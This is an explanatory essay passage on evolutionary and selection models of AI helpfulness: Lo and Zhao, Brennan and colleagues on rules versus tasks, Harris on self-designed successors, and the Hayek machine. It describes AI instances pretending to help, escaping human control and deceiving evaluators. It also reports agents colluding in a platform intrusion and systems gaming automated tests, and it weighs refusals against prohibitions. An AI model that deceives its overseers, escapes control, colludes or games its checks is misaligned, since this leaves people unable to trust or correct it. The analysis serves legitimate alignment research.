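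People may also stop checking which AIs have been helpful, because checking takes effort and careless people benefit from helpful AI too. In the example, if careful people are 95% accurate and everyone else chooses at random, selection favours any help only when more than 79% of people are careful. If careful people gain nothing extra from their effort, they leave slightly fewer descendants than careless people and gradually disappear. If they keep part of the benefit, careful checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it.

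This free-riding problem is real, but the model probably makes it look harder to solve than it is. Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited trait, with human generations lasting 25 to 30 years. Societies often solve such problems faster by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors.

While people still decide which AIs run, they can also penalise the unhelpful ones. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, there are no failures or rewards, and helping reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. People misjudge one instance in ten. Real help wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's offspring. Below that range, unhelpful instances leave more offspring than helpful ones despite the penalty. Above it, pretending wins, because people sometimes penalise helpful instances by mistake but never catch the pretenders.

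Helpfulness that people have enforced may fade after they lose control. If they no longer favour helpful instances at all, and helping reduces reproduction by 5% per cycle, the size of a wholly helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 cycles. The decline was much slower where people kept restoring helpful instances accurately. In simulations with 50 cycles to a human generation, the average share of helpful behaviour was still at least 0.87 during the first generation after control ended, although it was falling towards a level between 0.20 and 0.48. An observer at that stage could easily conclude that the AIs would stay helpful.

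### Would it be enough help?

A lineage that helps some of the time might still do more harm than good. Lo and Zhao represent the growth rate of the human population as

g + L[fb − (1 − f)d].

Here g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit of helpful activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. L is AI's influence, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If that influence can grow without limit, human growth stays positive only if f is above

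d/(b + d).

If help does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, AI has to help more than half the time to benefit people overall. The share of 0.146 in the example would be enough only if help did about six times as much good as self-directed activity did harm.

Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI that can't recover from failures without people can't drive them to extinction, even if it helps them too little. As the human population shrinks, people can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI and it does less harm to people. People die out only if AI, without their help, can recover and grow faster than they do.

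Luck can decide the outcome when the human and AI populations affect each other. A larger human population can restore more AI, which makes help more valuable to an AI lineage, and more help lets the human population grow. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories with the same starting point and different random failures. In 52% of them, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one successful history, five failures in the first generation slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to build up their capacity for repair, whereas an unsuccessful history had only one failure in that generation.

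Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of parameters, with no ordinary rewards and AI unable to recover by itself. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them. A 20% bonus for the instances people favoured raised this to 36.4%. With more frequent failures, higher accuracy, help that used fewer resources and less help required, the combined figure was 99.7% even without a bonus. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so they are not probabilities of survival. Nobody has a record of such failures that could be used to estimate how common they are.

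### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model's choice between two actions leaves out most of what commercial AI does now. A translation service that people gladly pay for helps them and earns its developer the money to run more copies, so this help needs no special repayment. The model is about help that doesn't pay for itself, such as telling a user something unwelcome or turning down a profitable but harmful job.

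It also leaves out the possibility that instances could imitate help using fewer resources when people are deciding which ones to restore. Suppose an instance could look helpful for 5% of its resources instead of 10%, and people restored it just as often as a helpful one. It would get the same protection for half the resources, so real help would disappear. In the example, about 35% of instances would only look helpful, more than twice as many as looked helpful before.

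Lo and Zhao include pretence only when they study penalties, and they assume that it can fool the tests people use to control AI but not the observations people later use to decide what to restore. The case for helpful AI depends heavily on that assumption. If AIs learned to exploit people's mistakes, people's accuracy would fall as selection continued, but the model holds it fixed unless people become less careful.

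Another assumption is that instances of the same lineage choose independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all did the same thing in each cycle, the lineage could not hedge, and selection would favour either complete help or none. With the numbers in the example, it would favour none. People would have to be more than 99.4% accurate for it to favour helping. Copies with the same weights may well behave alike, so the share of 0.146 could be too high even if the other numbers were right.

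Selection in the model is also slow compared with changes in AI. After human control ended in Lo and Zhao's simulations, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to come close to the share that selection favoured. Even with three-month cycles, that is at least 150 years. Costs, accuracy and autonomy would change long before then, and developers could redesign the systems at any time. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of selection than to how helpful AI will be.

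The equation for human growth is the weakest part of the model. Lo and Zhao assume that an AI's self-directed activity harms people, and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant. They do not derive the equation from how people work, consume or share resources. If an AI that ignored people did them no harm, the human population would keep growing however little the AI helped. The equation also treats help as something that raises population growth, although people in rich countries tend to have fewer children than people in poor ones. An AI could therefore be classed as harmful in the model even if it made people's lives much better, because their numbers fell.

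## Can people design the selection process instead of the goals?

In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, selection favours helpful AI only when people reward or restore the right systems. If people can arrange such conditions, they may be able to shape an AI's goals by designing the environment that selects among AI systems, without writing the goals down.

### Splitting copies between a task and a rule

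AI agents sometimes have to choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. For example, an assistant might get an urgent request for a document from someone who may not be allowed to see it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies which ways of settling such conflicts selection would favour.

In their model, all copies in a lineage face the same situation at the same time, and the environment then rewards either the task or good conduct. As in Lo and Zhao's model of a mistaken evaluator, only copies that took the rewarded action leave offspring (m each). Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A lineage that always did the task would last five generations on average. If a share f of the copies does the task, the lineage's average log growth is

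log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f).

The lineage grows fastest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8, or an 80 to 20 split of its copies. A copy that follows this split succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, but it would succeed 80% of the time if it always did the task.

The split helps only because every copy gets the same verdict. If each copy served a different customer, and the customers judged independently, the lineage would grow fastest by always doing the task. If the copies shared a single verdict in half the generations and got separate verdicts in the rest, it would grow fastest by doing the task about 88% of the time.

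Customers might not want copies to split their decisions. Someone asking for a document wants the right decision about that document, and she gains nothing if other copies decide differently. The result is more reassuring if people never reward sending a certain kind of document, because the lineage then grows fastest when no copy sends it.

### Task-only, fixed-weight and learned policies

Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of policy. One, the task-only policy, always finishes the task. It grows fastest in training when an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished, but it fails once people also reward conduct.

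They illustrate the concern with an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During a test of about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks, the agents used a shared software registry as a message board, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were scored only on whether they captured a "flag" from a target program, and the intended route was closed for 30 to 40% of the targets. Nobody has established how the agents acquired this behaviour, so the incident illustrates the problem but isn't evidence for the model.

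A fixed-weight policy adds up the two objectives. If T is how much the task is worth and C is how serious the breach would be, it does the task with probability

1/(1 + e^(2.98C − 2.18T)).

These weights lose the least growth in a simulated environment with 144 kinds of situation. People never reward the task in 60 of them. For a breach of seriousness 2.5, which people never reward, the policy does the task 0.5% of the time when T is 1, 29% when T is 3, and 97% when T is 5. If a request were urgent enough, the assistant would therefore send a document that it should never send. Designers could prevent this by giving the task no weight, but the agent would then do the task at most half the time, even where people usually want it done.

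A learned policy keeps separate counts for each situation. If the situation has come up n times and people rewarded the task in k of them, the policy does the task with probability

(a + k)/(a + b + n),

where a and b are starting counts for the task and for conduct. The value of the task doesn't appear in the formula, so a more urgent request makes no difference. With a = b = 1, the learned policy overtook the best fixed weights after about nine encounters with each situation. After about 139 encounters, its growth regret was 0.005 nats a generation, against 0.074 for the fixed weights.

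Selection can produce the same result without learning. If many lineages each have a fixed split between the two actions, and these splits start out evenly spread from 0 to 1, then as the better-fitting lineages grow, the population's average split exactly follows the counting formula. Brennan and colleagues call the learning process socialization when people supply the rewards.

The comparison favours the learned policy, because the same situations recur and people's judgments don't change. In a new situation, the policy has only its starting counts. An agent could use experience from similar situations, but the model includes no way to recognise them.

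### How task-only training undoes good conduct

Developers may give an agent further training after people have taught it good conduct. Ignoring the starting counts, an agent that has received 20 rewards for the task and 80 for conduct in some situation does the task 20% of the time. If every later reward is for the task, the counts are equal after 60 more rewards, and the agent then does the task half the time.

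An agent with counts of 40 and 160 also does the task 20% of the time, but needs 120 task-only rewards to reach an even balance. A developer who tested the two agents before retraining would see no difference between them, although one would take twice as long to retrain.

Violations start well before the balance is even. The table shows what happens in a situation where people have only ever rewarded conduct, with starting counts of one each and someone checking one copy's action each time:

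| Earlier rewards for conduct | Task-only rewards needed to reach an even balance | Encounter by which a violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

An agent with a hundred times as much human experience goes only about nine times as long before its first violation. If someone checked 100 copies at once, even of the agent with 1,000 conduct rewards, they would probably see a violation by the fourth encounter.

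Agents that forget are much easier to corrupt. If an agent moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome each time, seven task-only rewards are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long people have trained it. A forgetful agent also recovers faster once people reward conduct again, so a long memory helps only if most of what the agent remembers is worth keeping.

### Experiments with small neural networks

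Brennan and colleagues then tested whether neural networks behave like the counting rule. Each network received the value of the task and the seriousness of the breach, and output a probability of doing the task. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward, and others learned by trial and error to repeat actions that had earned a reward. Some trained only on the newest observation, while others also replayed examples from their whole history. All received about 139 human rewards per situation, followed by about 21 task-only rewards.

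In situations where people had never rewarded the task, the prediction network with replay did the task 12% of the time after the task-only phase, close to the counting rule's 13%. The prediction networks without replay did the task more than 97% of the time after only three or four task-only rewards per situation.

The trial-and-error network with replay resisted best and never did the task in those situations. But it had learned to always take the action people rewarded more often, instead of splitting its choices between the two actions. In the model, a lineage that does this dies out the first time people reward the other action.

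It also broke the rule more often when the task was worth more than it had been in training. At twice the highest training value, it broke the rule 69% of the time, compared with 9% for the prediction network with replay, though both had rarely done so within the training range. One prediction network received an extra input marking the situations in which people never rewarded the task. It broke the rule 43% of the time at the higher value, compared with 8% for the same network without that input.

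Replay also preserved bad lessons. When task-only training came first, with about 14 rewards per situation, the prediction network with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations of human rewards. Without replay, the rate fell below about 10% within about 30 generations.

These networks were small and took two or three numbers as input, so the results show that memory and the training target can matter, but not how much they matter in language models.

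### When should designers forbid an action outright?

A learned policy always keeps some chance of breaking a rule, because its starting count for the task never disappears. Over 139 encounters with a situation where people never reward the task, an agent that starts with counts of one each for the task and for conduct would break the rule 4.5 times on average. Raising the starting count for conduct to 10,000 lowers that average to 0.014. But if one violation by any copy ended the whole deployment, 100 copies would have only a 25% chance of getting through 139 encounters each. A hard prohibition removes this risk by making the action impossible, and training only on the task cannot weaken it. A written instruction to refuse is weaker, because a language model may not follow it.

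The danger is that the designers may be wrong about what people reward. Suppose people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time. In the model, a lineage with the prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average. A deployment of 100 copies that starts with counts of one each has a 92% chance of surviving 139 encounters. With a starting count of 10,000 for conduct, its chance of surviving that long is 0.1%, hardly better than with a prohibition.

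Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should forbid an action where they are sure people never reward it, and otherwise leave it to learning. A mistaken prohibition does harm largely because their main model assumes that a copy that wrongly refuses leaves no offspring. If copies that wrongly refused kept half their offspring, and copies that broke the rule still left none, a lineage would do best by always refusing unless people rewarded the task more than half the time. Companies rarely withdraw an assistant because it refused one request, so prohibitions probably do less harm than the model implies. The model also omits a third option, asking a person before sending the document.

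### What if AIs design their own successors?

The copies in this model inherit their lineage's policy. Harris instead considers AIs that design their own successors, which may have little in common with their parents. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give it for producing successors. No design ever reappears on its own, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree.

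Giving more computing power to the best programs does not guarantee that fitness will rise. If each program designs only one kind of successor, and each successor is worse than the last, people have nothing better to choose. A program's long-run success also depends more on its descendants' fitness than on its own. For example, a program with a fitness of 3 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1 will grow to three times its original number and stay there. A program with a fitness of 1.5 whose descendants also have a fitness of 1.5 will overtake it in the third generation.

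Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest fitness of any reachable design if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only reproduces itself unchanged. Locked copies stop good designs from disappearing when their successors are worse. Developers could approximate locked copies by keeping unmodified versions of earlier systems in the competition.

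High fitness doesn't guarantee that the programs are good for people. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, a population in which almost every program was excellent might still be too dangerous.

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its ability and its success at deceiving human evaluators, and that the two evolve independently. If ability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 4, a program needs the maximum of both to reach the highest possible fitness of 14. With locking, the population approaches that maximum. Better evaluators might cut deception's contribution from 4 units to 1, but deception would still increase in the population until more of it no longer raised fitness.

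The result depends on deception increasing fitness, which it would not do if evaluators caught deceivers often enough. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and how AIs might respond to people's behavior.

### Can objective tests replace human judgment?

Harris suggests selecting AIs by their performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgment. An AI can't raise its score through charm when a program checks its calculations. He expects this approach to remove selection for deceiving human evaluators, though he concedes that AIs may still find ways to score well without being useful.

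Ofria's digital organisms and the Darwin Gödel Machine both produced misleading results on automated tests, with no human judge involved. But developers who find a loophole in an automated test can close it and retest every system, whereas they can't easily make human judges immune to flattery.

A more serious problem is that many things people care about have no objective test. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether advice to a grieving person was kind or a refusal was sensible. If the fitness criterion omits such qualities, AI systems may gradually lose them, as happened with refusals when language-model agents trained themselves to code. If the criterion instead uses something countable, such as the number of refusals, selection will favour systems that score well on that count, whether or not their refusals are sensible.

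Harris would remove human judgment because it can reward deception. Brennan and colleagues want people to keep deciding which copies survive, since the model's agents learn good conduct only from human rewards. Developers could use objective tests for abilities where such tests exist, and human judgment for conduct. They could also delay some judgments until the results are known. For example, a customer can judge tax advice better after the tax office has replied than when she receives it. People could still be fooled into rewarding deception, but in fewer cases.

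### The rules of the Hayek machine

Another approach is to design the rules by which programs deal with one another. In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a small economy of competing programs and named it the Hayek machine, after the economist. As Baum describes in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, the machine's price mechanism is meant to teach it how much future reward to expect from using a given program. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version.

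Each program has some money, and auctions decide which program owns the whole problem at any time. In each auction, every program works out what it would do and bids its estimate of what the result would be worth, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. Rich programs create altered copies of themselves, and the system removes programs that lose their starting capital.

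One test was to copy a stack of coloured blocks, with a reward only for a finished copy. Suppose one program buys the problem for 2 units, clears away some wrong blocks and sells it for 5. A second program adds correct blocks and sells it for 8 to a third, which declares the stack finished and collects a reward of 10. All three make a profit. A program would lose money if it bought the problem for 5 and left the blocks in such a bad state that no other program would pay more than 3.

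Starting from random code, the system evolved programs that specialised in clearing, stacking or finishing. With a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks, the best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks. Other learning methods solved problems with stacks of at most eight blocks. Without that function, the system still solved problems with stacks of about 50.

Baum and Durdanovic attribute this success to a few rules, partly taken from Miller and Drexler. Everything must belong to some program, trades must be voluntary, and any money one program pays must go to another. Under these rules, if the other programs make only profitable trades, a new program can earn money only by increasing the total reward the system gets from solving problems.

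The researchers then broke the rules on purpose. When programs could create money, they learned to do that instead of solving the hard problems. When the system chose auction winners at random, with higher bids only raising the odds, an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the problem by outbidding everyone else. Those runs never solved stacks of more than six blocks. A tax on computing had to stay very small, because a larger one took money out of the economy until only essentially random programs were left.

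The rules made it unprofitable for programs to cheat one another, but they had no effect on whether the task was worth doing. Baum and Durdanovic chose the reward, and the programs would have divided the work just as readily if they had been rewarded for knocking the stack down.

A newer system, *Economy of Minds*, replaces the small programs with language-model agents that share one model but have different prompts, bids and amounts of money. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that researchers have used it for tasks in mathematics, finance and hardware design. The work supports the idea that better coordination rules, like stronger models, can make a group of models more capable. This idea is about ability, and people would still choose the reward, as they did in Baum's system.

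### Is this just another way to specify goals?

To a large extent, people can design the selection process. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, the fastest-growing split between actions matches how often the environment rewards each one. Someone who sets the environment to reward one action 80% of the time and the other 20% has therefore chosen an 80–20 split, much as if she had written it into the code. In Harris's model, people choose what earns computing power, and Baum and Durdanovic chose to reward finished stacks.

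Working this way does have an advantage, though, because people can often judge a case without being able to state a rule that covers it. To write the learned policy by hand for the simulated environment, a designer would have to specify 144 probabilities, and a real assistant has to handle far more than 144 kinds of situation. With a learned policy, people only have to react to the cases that come up. This advantage comes from learning and doesn't require selection. Developers already get it by training models on human ratings.

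The Hayek machine shows a benefit more specific to selection. Baum and Durdanovic specified the final result, and selection found the intermediate jobs and the programs to do them. It is also easier to check whether programs follow the machine's rules than whether they have good goals. Anyone can add up the accounts to see whether a program has created money, but there is no similar test for goals.

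The drawback is that a goal implicit in thousands of rewards is harder to read and debate than a written one. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards may not represent everyone's preferences equally. Mistakes can also take a long time to undo. If people reward the wrong action 1,000 times, an agent with a long memory needs about 1,000 rewards for the right one just to balance its behaviour between the two. Since several motives can produce the same behaviour, an agent that behaves as rewarded may still not have the goal people intended.

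Designers rarely control the whole environment either. Suppose a developer always rewards good conduct in some situation, but a quarter of the agent's rewards come from customers who reward only the task. The agent will learn to do the task instead about a quarter of the time. The developer could lower that share by giving more rewards, but could eliminate it only by stopping the agent from learning from those customers or by forbidding it to do the task in that situation.
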